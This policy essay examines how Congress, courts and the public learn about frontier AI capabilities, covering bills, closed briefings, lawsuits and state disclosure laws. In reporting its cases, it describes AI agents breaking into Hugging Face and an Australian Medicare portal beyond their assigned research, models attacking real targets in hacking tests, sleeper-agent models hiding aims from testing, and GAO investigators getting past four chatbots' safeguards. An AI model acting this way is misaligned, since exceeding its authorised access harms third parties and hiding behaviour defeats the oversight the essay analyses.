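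In July, Restrepo (2026) wrote in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that Lori Trahan's House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), might become the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier AI. By early December the bill had a revised version and two rivals, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act with sponsors from both parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a testing regime and the government could block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would also require a licence before any release. The bills would leave stronger state transparency laws in place.

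The bipartisan American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would send the information to the NSA. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the agency access to covered models, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, before first releasing a model or releasing a substantially modified one. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate the model, or 60 with an extension. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic sponsor, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews. That argument supports having the NSA do the testing but doesn't justify giving the results to the NSA alone.

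Members of Congress keep leaving themselves off the list, and may assume that they can ask the agency later. Experience with the government's testing centre suggests otherwise. CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), stopped publishing its model reviews in June. Members of Congress began asking why in August, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). By November, two former officials were saying that the centre's staff had to report informally to a White House office. If so, a committee that depends on CAISSI for its facts would now be getting them from people who answer to the president's staff.

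A bill introduced in the House on 25 June would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Chuck Grassley introduced with senators from both parties in May 2025, would protect employees who take concerns about AI security to the authorities, including members of Congress. Forethought wants similar protection for people who work on classified AI. That would matter most if an agency secretly held an AI advantage, since there might be no company employee who knew about it.

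All this depends on Congress passing a law. In September some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until members had voted on AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. The elections may help. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The law firm still thinks the scope and timing of any law are uncertain, because the president and the new majorities come from different parties. Forethought sees the annual defence and intelligence bills as a way round this, because they have to pass and it is easier to attach new provisions to them. A one-paragraph duty to notify a committee would fit quite well in one of these bills.

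### What members heard about the strongest models

In 2026 some members of Congress learned about the strongest models, mostly because companies offered to tell them. On 18 March Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, held a closed session with members of both parties on the House Homeland Security Committee. Thomas (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Clark Briefs Lawmakers Amid Suit* that they discussed security, AI governance and the copying of advanced systems. They touched only briefly on Anthropic's lawsuit over the Pentagon's supply-chain label.

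On 23 April Anthropic and OpenAI briefed the same committee's staff in separate classified sessions. They covered Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from the public, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber. These were among the first such briefings on the hacking risks of the companies' new models, according to News' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026). The briefings were already better than Rockefeller's in 2003, which he had to attend without staff.

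In June the committee's Republican chair, Andrew Garbarino, described another closed session. Anthropic had told Mythos to find a flaw in a banking system and take money from accounts. Mythos did so, then fixed the flaw. The News International's *'It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026) quotes him as saying, "They showed us what it could do, and it's scary." A demonstration like this gets people's attention, and it probably taught the members more than a table of scores would have. But it doesn't show how often the attack works, or whether it would work against a bank with a competent security team. The company also picks the example, and Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration at the time, had reasons to want friends in Congress.

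Information also reached Congress through the executive, and some of it became garbled on the way. On 11 June Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told an open hearing of the Banking Committee that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He named General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, as his source. An unnamed official later told the Associated Press that in a test the model had found weaknesses in secret government systems within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports that the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

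Warner may have misremembered, Rudd may have overstated the result, or the official may have been playing it down. A written test report would have shown whether the model had exploited the flaws or only found them. Instead, the public first heard of the exercise from one senator's remark and had nothing to check it against.

### The Senate inquiry into OpenAI

Members also sought information that a company had not offered. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, members of the House asked for the company's internal incident logs by 24 August. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that they received some of the logs on 31 August. Greg Casar, a Democrat, complained to Sam Altman that six days of supervised access for investigators the company chose was no substitute for releasing the records. Democrats were then in the minority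 in the House and couldn't issue subpoenas alone, so OpenAI could respond slowly.

The next request came from a member of the majority. On 9 September Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent Altman a six-page letter with 16 questions, asking for answers and documents by 1 October. He asked why OpenAI had let its tests continue after seeing signs that agents were misbehaving, and he asked about every earlier incident in which its agents had compromised a system. Solender and Curi (2026) first reported the letter, in *Scoop*, on 10 September.

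Hawley's letter relied on the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, and on the gaps in it. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that the investigators mainly looked at one week in July and didn't establish when OpenAI learned what its agents were doing. Hawley pointed out that they couldn't query the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents' attack activity, and that OpenAI had removed many important details about it. This is a useful way to combine the two kinds of recipient, because the outside experts could describe their findings and the gaps in them, and a senator who wouldn't have known where to look could then ask about the gaps.

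Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, also wrote to Altman on the same day. He asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they need to assess its models. He was using his influence over the company to try to get information to the executive, much as the bills would.

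Hawley's subcommittee held a public hearing on 30 September. Chris Painter, METR's president, asked the government and the companies to tell the public more about capabilities, safeguards and incidents, and several senators supported him. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Hawley mostly talked about making developers pay for harm.

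### Australia's Medicare portal

Australia's parliament had a similar case with a more complete record of who knew what. An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was assigned to research medical spending. It failed to get private data from one Australian agency and then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by Services Australia, which administers the national health insurance scheme. The table follows the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) up to the third week of September, and press reports after that.

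| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Who learned of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent breaks into the portal | Nobody, as far as the records show |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing old training and test runs | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public | Nobody yet, because the email goes unnoticed |
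| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox | Services Australia |
| About 19 September | Word reaches the top of government | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator |
| Late September | Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announces the breach | The public and, apparently, most of parliament |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer answers questions in Sydney | The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, on the record |
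| 23 November | A minister tables almost 100 pages of emails and texts after a senator's request | Parliament and the public |

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its own staff had recorded what happened. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the committee that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he thought the company had learned to pass on even partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have found the breach by itself.

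The government also contributed to the delay. OpenAI told the executive on 10 September, but the information sat in an inbox for about a day and a half and then took another week to reach the prime minister's office. A rule that only required informing the government would have allowed this delay. Notice to a named committee and a named official on the same day would have been hard to overlook.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologized at the hearing, promised to notify affected parties immediately, and said it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would support mandatory reporting of breaches. Australia was already considering such a rule. But Altman declined to appear, and a parliament has little power to make a foreign executive who stays abroad testify. Most legislatures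 would be in the same position, since only a few countries have a frontier developer.

Kwon also said the breach was not very sophisticated. The committee couldn't test that claim, or find out what else the model could have broken into, without help from someone who had access to the model.

### Who would read the reports

Caputo describes a "capability-accountability trap" in modern government. Agencies need experts to deal with complicated technology, but the experts' work then becomes too complicated for Congress and the courts to oversee. He writes about agencies, but the problem is at least as bad with a frontier developer, which knows its model better than any agency does.

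From the 1970s until 1995, Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment that wrote reports on technical questions for its committees. The office's governing board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, so neither side could easily suppress an unwelcome report. In 1984 the office published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became defence secretary, on Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. Carter had access to classified information but wrote the paper for the public. He concluded that the chance of a near-perfect defence was too remote to base policy on. The Pentagon demanded that the office withdraw the paper. The office asked outside experts to review it and kept it in circulation.

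For frontier AI, a legislature would need something like the Office of Technology Assessment, an expert body of its own that has access to the secret material and can contradict the executive in public without revealing secrets. The new Republican majority closed the office in 1995 to save about $22 million a year. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created it, so it could bring the office back just by funding it, as Forethought suggests. It would take a few years to hire good people, who could earn far more at the companies they would be assessing.

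The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, has started testing AI. In spring 2026, at the request of Democratic senator Maggie Hassan, its investigators secretly tried to get Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT to help plan attacks. They got past the safeguards of all four in less than 12 hours of testing each, and judged the plans largely viable. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the GAO withheld its prompts and methods, and agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare the companies.

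Congress can find out some things for itself, but the investigators used products that anyone can sign up for, and a secret advantage would not be among them. To test a model in internal deployment, the GAO would need a law giving it access to developers. Forethought also wants the GAO to have more capacity to audit the government's own use of AI in national security, where the intelligence agencies have long resisted its auditors.

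Fellowships are cheaper and quicker. TechCongress, a nonprofit programme, places people with technical backgrounds in congressional offices for about a year. A fellow could explain to a senator that "found a vulnerability" and "broke in" mean different things, which might have helped Warner. But a year is short, and many fellows will later want jobs in the industry.

Caputo's own remedy is to use AI. A committee's staff could have a model search a 10,000-page record, explain the technical terms and identify the assumptions a conclusion depends on. This is already possible for many documents, and it would help most with material that members never read. But the best models come from the companies under scrutiny, so a committee investigating one developer should at least use another's system and have someone on staff who knows enough to notice when an answer looks wrong.

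Congress may also change its committees. Van Hollen proposed a joint committee on AI, which would bring the two chambers together, as the atomic committee did, and give cleared technical staff one place to work. On 1 December Chuck Schumer defeated him in the contest to lead the Senate's Democrats, and Schumer hasn't said what he thinks of the idea. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, hadn't ruled out a select panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions.

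## Telling the courts

A committee chair can ask for a briefing on a secret AI system at any time, but a judge has to wait for somebody to bring a case. American federal courts may rule only on real disputes between parties, and in 1793 the Supreme Court refused to answer George Washington's questions about the law of neutrality. Ethics rules generally stop a judge from discussing a pending case privately with one side. Each side can normally see the evidence that the other relies on, so telling a judge usually means telling the opposing party too.

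The person who sues must also show an injury. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance because the plaintiffs, including Amnesty International, couldn't show that the agency was intercepting their messages or was about to. Victims of a secret hacking system would have the same difficulty.

Courts are still worth telling because federal judges serve for life and the president can't dismiss them. A judge can also order an official to stop something the same day, whereas Congress would need to pass a law.

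### What the proposals would have judges do

Davidson and colleagues mention two jobs for courts, overseeing a centralised AI project and vetoing unlawful orders to autonomous weapons. An ordinary court would be badly placed to do either. Overseeing a project means asking questions continuously, so it would need a special court with its own staff. A veto has to come quickly. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 lets the attorney general start urgent surveillance and apply to a court up to seven days later, but a coup could be over by then. A veto seems more workable if it covers only the use of these weapons inside the country, where a commander can more often wait for a judge.

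Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which a popular president replaces civil servants with AI systems that put his directives first, and the courts give in to pressure and allow it.

Forethought proposes automatic flags for government AI systems. These could go to a body like the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears surveillance applications in secret and usually from the government alone. Its judges already handle classified material, but the court has no investigators to follow up a flag. Forethought also wants agencies to keep comprehensive logs of their AI use and treat them as federal records. The logs could matter more to courts than the flags, because the law bars officials from deleting federal records at will, and a judge could order an agency to produce them years later.

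Britain has a way to inform judges about technology outside of court cases. Serving or retired senior judges have to approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants. The commissioner who leads these judges has a Technology Advisory Panel, which advises on how changing technology affects surveillance. Developers could brief a panel like this on what new models can do.

### How a judge can learn a secret

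Courts most often learn about an AI capability through a warrant application, in which police or intelligence officers ask a judge for permission to search. The application can stay sealed, so the officers can describe a sensitive tool without telling the suspect or the public. But the judge normally hears only from the officers, so no opposing party can point out what they left out.

A judge can also inspect evidence privately during a court case. In criminal cases, under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, the judge reads the secret material and may let prosecutors give the defence a summary. Defence lawyers with security clearances can often read the original but can't show it to their client. If the government refuses to release something the defence needs, the judge can dismiss the charges.

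Cleared lawyers are harder to arrange in civil cases, because the government decides who gets a clearance. British courts use special advocates, cleared barristers who argue for a party in closed hearings. Once they have read the secret material, they generally can't discuss the case with that party, who may be the only person able to say that the government made a mistake.

Finally, federal judges can appoint their own experts, but they seldom do and have often relied on the government's experts instead. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who admitted during the Supreme Court's discussions of a pollution case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." In 2024 the Court stopped deferring to agencies about what laws mean, but judges still give them considerable latitude on technical facts.

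Caputo proposes that an agency using AI to make decisions should keep a dossier on each system, recording its purpose, its test results, how the agency monitors it and which version the agency used. Courts would then defer to agencies that could show proper audits. The dossiers would give judges something concrete to check, but they would cover only the systems that an agency admits to using.

### The state secrets privilege

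The government can also keep evidence out of a civil case altogether. Under the state secrets privilege, the head of a department tells the court that disclosing the evidence would endanger national security. If the judge accepts this, nobody may use the evidence, and the judge may dismiss the case if it can't go on without that evidence.

The Supreme Court set out the modern rule on state secrets in *United States v. Reynolds* in 1953. Three widows had sued over the crash of a B-29 bomber that was testing secret electronic equipment, and the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report. The Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. The Air Force declassified the report decades later. It described maintenance failures and contained no technical details of the secret equipment.

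Courts still dismiss cases because of the state secrets privilege. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, sued over the NSA's collection of messages from the internet's main cables. In 2021 a federal appeals court agreed that Wikimedia had enough public evidence to dispute whether the NSA was copying its messages, but dismissed the case because the NSA couldn't defend itself without revealing secrets. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2023. A lawsuit over a classified AI system would probably end the same way unless Congress changed the rule.

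### Police and cell-site simulators

A cell-site simulator imitates a mobile phone mast. Nearby phones connect to it and reveal their identifying numbers, which lets police find a particular phone, even inside a house. It also picks up the phones of everyone else in the area. The FBI let local police have the devices only if they signed non-disclosure agreements. Baltimore's 2011 agreement required prosecutors to drop a case, if the FBI asked, rather than reveal details of the device.

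Some judges therefore approved searches without knowing what they were approving. In Tacoma, Washington, judges signed more than 170 orders from 2009 onwards that police treated as permission to use a simulator. The applications didn't mention the device, and the judges learned of its use from a newspaper in 2014. They then required police to say when they wanted to use it and not to keep data about other people's phones. The state legislature passed similar rules into law the following year.

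A federal judge in Texas, Brian Owsley, had been more suspicious in 2012. He refused an application partly because the agents hadn't explained the technology, how long they would run it or what they would do with innocent people's data. He could notice that these explanations were missing without any secret information.

In court, the secrecy sometimes helped defendants. A Baltimore detective cited the agreement when he refused to explain how police had found a phone. Judge Barry Williams replied, "You don't have a nondisclosure agreement with the court," and threatened to hold him in contempt. Prosecutors withdrew the evidence. In Florida, a man faced at least four years in prison for robbery. After a judge ordered police to show their simulator to his lawyers, prosecutors offered him six months' probation.

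In 2016 a Maryland appeals court ruled that Baltimore police had needed a warrant to trace Kerron Andrews to a house with a cell-site simulator. They had obtained only an order of the kind meant for recording the numbers a phone calls. The court excluded the gun they had found from evidence and said that their non-disclosure agreement had prevented judges from assessing whether the search was constitutional. By then Baltimore police had used the devices thousands of times over about nine years. The Justice Department had already changed its policy in 2015, telling federal agents to get a warrant in most cases and to explain to the judge how the device works and that it affects other people's phones.

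### What the surveillance court wasn't told

From 2006 the surveillance court let the NSA collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. Analysts could search them only with phone numbers they had good reason to link to terrorism. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been automatically comparing new records with a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met that standard. The government had repeatedly given the court inaccurate descriptions of the list.

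Judge Reggie Walton found that the NSA had broken the safeguards so often that they had "never functioned effectively". He made the agency get the court's permission for each search, except to prevent an imminent death, and lifted that restriction in the autumn. The NSA explained that no single person had fully understood how the system worked. This is a worrying precedent for AI, since developers often can't predict everything a model will do.

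In 2011 the government admitted that the NSA's collection from internet cables, which the court had been approving since 2008, also swept in bundles that included messages unrelated to any target. Judge John Bates used the NSA's review of a sample of about 50,000 items to estimate that the agency was acquiring up to 56,000 purely domestic messages a year. He found that its rules for handling the bundles broke both the statute and the constitution. He noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major programme. The NSA tightened its rules, and he approved them that November.

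Both judges acted firmly once they had the facts, but they had to wait for the government to correct itself. The public learned of the rulings in 2013, after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about the programmes. In 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records and required the court to name a panel of outside lawyers and experts it could ask for a second opinion. The panel helped more with legal arguments than with undisclosed facts. In 2017 another judge on the court, Rosemary Collyer, criticised the NSA for a lack of candour over further improper searches.

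### A warrant for an AI search

Suppose FBI agents are investigating a leak and ask a judge for a warrant to search an official's email account. They tell the judge they will use "an automated analysis tool", but not that the tool is an AI agent that can use any passwords it finds to open other accounts. If the suspect has written to 300 people, and each of them has written to 300 others with no overlap, the AI agent could reach about 90,000 more mailboxes in two steps, including those of legislators' staff.

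The application looks routine because it names one account, and the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to describe the place to be searched. But if the system wrongly flags one innocent mailbox in a thousand, it would also cast suspicion on about 90 people the judge had never heard of. A defendant can challenge a warrant if agents recklessly or deliberately misled the judge, but he would first have to find out about the tool, and most of the 90,000 people would never be defendants.

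The judge could avoid much of this by asking a few questions before she signs:

- Which model and version will you use, and what can it reach from this account?
- How often has it gone beyond its instructions in tests?
- What will physically stop it from doing so here?
- Will you keep a complete record of its actions for the court?

The agents can answer without revealing how the system breaks into anything, but they may not know the whole answer. Even AISI's researchers, who test models for a living, couldn't fully explain why models had gone after real targets in their hacking tests. The judge should therefore limit what the system can access, which she can do without understanding the model. For example, she could have the agents copy the account onto a computer with no network connection and run the model there.

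Such questions help only when officials ask for permission, and a president's office that wanted to read its opponents' messages in secret wouldn't apply for a warrant.

### Anthropic's lawsuit

Courts have already had to consider how a frontier model works, in the dispute over the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk label. Anthropic sued twice because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. One case had a hearing in California, which Roger Parloff covered for the legal website Lawfare. He explains that the other went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

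In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August 2026. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, who was also the official negotiating with the company. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

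Two Anthropic executives answered in sworn declarations that once the Pentagon has a model, Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before anyone uses it. The government offered no evidence against this, stopped pressing its claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin concluded that the label rested on a basic misunderstanding of the technology, which the company could have cleared up if officials had asked.

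The case needed no secret procedures, because the government filed its entire record publicly. Lin also held that before officials label a domestic company a security risk, they must normally show it the unclassified material they rely on and let it reply. She found that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had sent congressional committees six identical letters that lacked the required discussion of milder measures. A court can therefore enforce a duty to inform Congress, provided an injured party sues.

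Lin's account of the technology came almost entirely from Anthropic. The government's record didn't cover it, and the government relied on one of Anthropic's declarations to describe the Pentagon's testing. She reasonably accepted evidence that nobody disputed, but an independent expert might have warned her that testing can miss deliberately hidden behaviour. Davidson and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers built "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. That worry applies to every developer's models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's.

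The case also showed that a developer may be unable to tell a court how its model is being used. Anthropic's ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans is only a contract term, and the company can't see whether the Pentagon obeys it. A judge investigating secret misuse would need the Pentagon's logs.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the label under the other statute by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would make Claude refuse tasks the contract allowed. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but held that a supplier can be a risk without bad motives. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds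 Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent, which argued that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The two courts could both be right about the technology, because Anthropic can't interfere with a model the Pentagon already has but can train the next one to refuse certain tasks. Henderson's point matters for disclosure, because a company that openly describes its model's limits gives the Pentagon the information it needs to plan around them. If openness counts against a supplier, others will have a reason to say less. Anthropic's public warnings have already come up in the case. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump cited the company's statements about the dangers of frontier AI in support of the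 Pentagon.

The D.C. ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors using it in defence work, but doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had chosen the label first and found reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the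 case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

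## Telling the public

Judge Lin could test the Pentagon's account of Claude because the government had filed its whole record publicly and Anthropic could respond to it. If developers published what their systems can do, people could check such claims without waiting for a lawsuit. Davidson and colleagues see full publication as the ideal and telling selected recipients as the fallback.

### Why publish by default

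The public includes voters, journalists, academics and rival companies, and nobody is in charge of all of them. A president can dismiss an agency head, and a chief executive can decline to renew an evaluator's contract, but neither can silence every newspaper and university, especially those abroad.

Publishing a fact also makes it hard for officials to keep it from the other branches. Senator Rockefeller had to keep a written record of his doubts about NSA surveillance in a sealed envelope, but any senator can read from a company's website in the Senate. People who sue the government can use published reports as evidence, though this doesn't always work. In 2022 the Supreme Court let the government refuse to confirm that the CIA had run a secret prison in Poland, although newspapers and the European Court of Human Rights had described it in detail. Likewise, a company's report about a hacking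 model wouldn't force an agency to admit using the model.

Publication also helps people act together, because those who have read the same newspaper can discuss what they read, unlike party leaders who have each had a private briefing.

Employees of rival companies can judge a developer's claims better than almost anyone, and their employers have a commercial reason to expose exaggeration. Davidson and colleagues also expect that if every developer publishes its safeguards against a coup, those with weak safeguards will come under pressure to improve them.

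Early notice also gives people time to prepare. Ball estimated in 2025 that any expensive AI capability would cost about a tenth as much within roughly 12 months, because algorithms were becoming about 400% more efficient each year and computing was getting cheaper. If that still holds, a hospital that reads that a model can take over small company networks has about a year to improve its security before many more people can afford to run something similar.

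### What can go wrong

Most readers can't tell what a test result means, and the coverage of GPT-6 Astra's scores showed that technology journalists can misinterpret them too. Readers also have existing opinions about AI. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. Someone from either group could take "3 successes in 10 attempts" as proof of what they already thought.

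Companies can also choose what to publish, and even a frightening result can be good advertising. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but held back the full version because people might use it to produce fake news and spam. The announcement got a lot of press, and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI's caution may have been sincere, but outsiders couldn't judge the danger without the full model.

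Bommasani and colleagues respond to this with an approach they call "trust but verify", in which policymakers would set clear standards for what companies publish and independent experts would check it. The standards would limit selective publication, because a company would have to report its bad results along with its good ones. Experts could also explain the results to everyone else. The US government divided the work in much the same way when it told the public about the atomic bomb.

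### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published a long account of the atomic bomb project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the project. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, had commissioned the report in 1944, so it was nearly ready when the government needed it.

Smyth wrote in his preface that citizens were ultimately responsible for the nation's policy and could decide wisely "only if they are informed". He didn't expect the average citizen to understand how a bomb worked, so he wrote for engineers and others with scientific training, who could explain it to their fellow citizens.

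The project's leaders agreed on rules for what Smyth could include. A fact had to be important for understanding the project as a whole, or be of real scientific interest and use to American scientists. It also had to meet at least one of these conditions:

- competent scientists generally knew it already
- they could work it out from what they knew, combined with the news that the project had succeeded
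- it had no real bearing on making atomic bombs
- a group of 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory

Readers learned which materials could fuel a bomb, how the project had produced them, and how a gun could set off the bomb by firing one piece of the material into another. They didn't learn about implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium. The government kept the method secret until 1951. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had already described it to the Soviet Union in 1945, so a hostile government knew about it several years before American voters did.

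The report also had a drawback for the United States, because Soviet publishers soon printed a Russian translation, which confirmed which production methods had worked. Groves accepted some risk of this kind partly because thousands of people who had worked on the project were about to start talking, and the report showed them clearly what they were allowed to discuss.

The omissions gave readers a skewed picture. The historian Rebecca Press Schwartz argued in her 2008 doctoral thesis that the rules let most of the physics through but held back much of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering. In her view, this helped create the popular belief that the bomb was mainly the work of physicists. A public account of an AI model could mislead people in the same way if it described at length how well the model does mathematics and left out its hacking ability, even if each omission had a good reason.

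Smyth's rules would suit AI quite well. A developer could publish a type of attack if a small, competent security team would find it within a year, and withhold working code for anything harder. But Smyth's report came out after Hiroshima had shown that an atomic bomb was possible. A developer's description of an unreleased model may be the first sign that an ability exists, and competitors may then hurry to match it.

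The Smyth Report also came too late to act as a check. Until the government announced the bombing of Hiroshima, most members of Congress knew no more about the bomb than the public did.

### What three states require

When Davidson and colleagues published their proposals in April 2025, no American law required a developer to publish the capabilities of a model it used only in-house. Three states have since passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and later amended it; the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

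According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two laws. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Biden used in 2023, and most duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The table compares who receives what information. The Illinois details come from the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the senate passed.

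| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | A safety framework, and a report on each released model with summaries of risk assessments | A safety framework and reports on released models | The same, plus a redacted report and a summary of a yearly independent audit |
| Sent only to state officials | Incident reports within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Incident reports within 72 hours, and summaries of risks from internal use, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Incident reports within 72 hours, and summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
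| Reaches the legislature | A yearly report with anonymised information about incidents, and individual incident reports if officials choose to pass them on | A yearly report from the new office | A yearly report like California's, due by January 2029, and individual incident reports if officials choose to pass them on |
| Internal use | The published framework must explain how the developer manages the risk, but the assessments stay confidential | The same approach | The same approach |

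#### What a reader can learn

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish basic facts about a model when releasing it, including the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Readers can learn almost nothing from these facts about how dangerous the model is. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and say how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can comply by publishing this information in a system card.

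A California State Assembly committee noted that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers can therefore still choose their own tests and describe them in their own words. For most companies, the law mainly requires what they were already doing.

The law does make developers' statements more reliable, though. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and any frontier developer breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. A journalist who notices that a company has ignored its own threshold can therefore report a possible violation, which she couldn't do when the frameworks were voluntary. Developers may redact some details, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why.

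Illinois goes further by requiring an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 under the senate's text. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the results. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. But auditors check whether the developer has complied with the law, not what its models can do. An auditor could truthfully report that a developer had followed its framework even if that framework ignored persuasion and political strategy.

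#### Models in internal use

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it "deploys" a model, meaning that it makes the model available to third parties. Giving third parties access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. A developer could therefore use a model in-house for a year without publishing anything about that model.

California considered a broader provision, labelled "Internal use assessment publication", in an August 2025 draft of SB 53, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that under the enacted law, large developers must send a summary of any such assessment to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries, which are exempt from public records requests.

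The schedule leaves gaps as well. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. With a summary due every 13 weeks, if staff started using a model at a random point in the cycle and the company announced it six weeks later, there would be a 54% chance that no summary fell due in between. A developer can also propose a different schedule, as long as it is reasonable.

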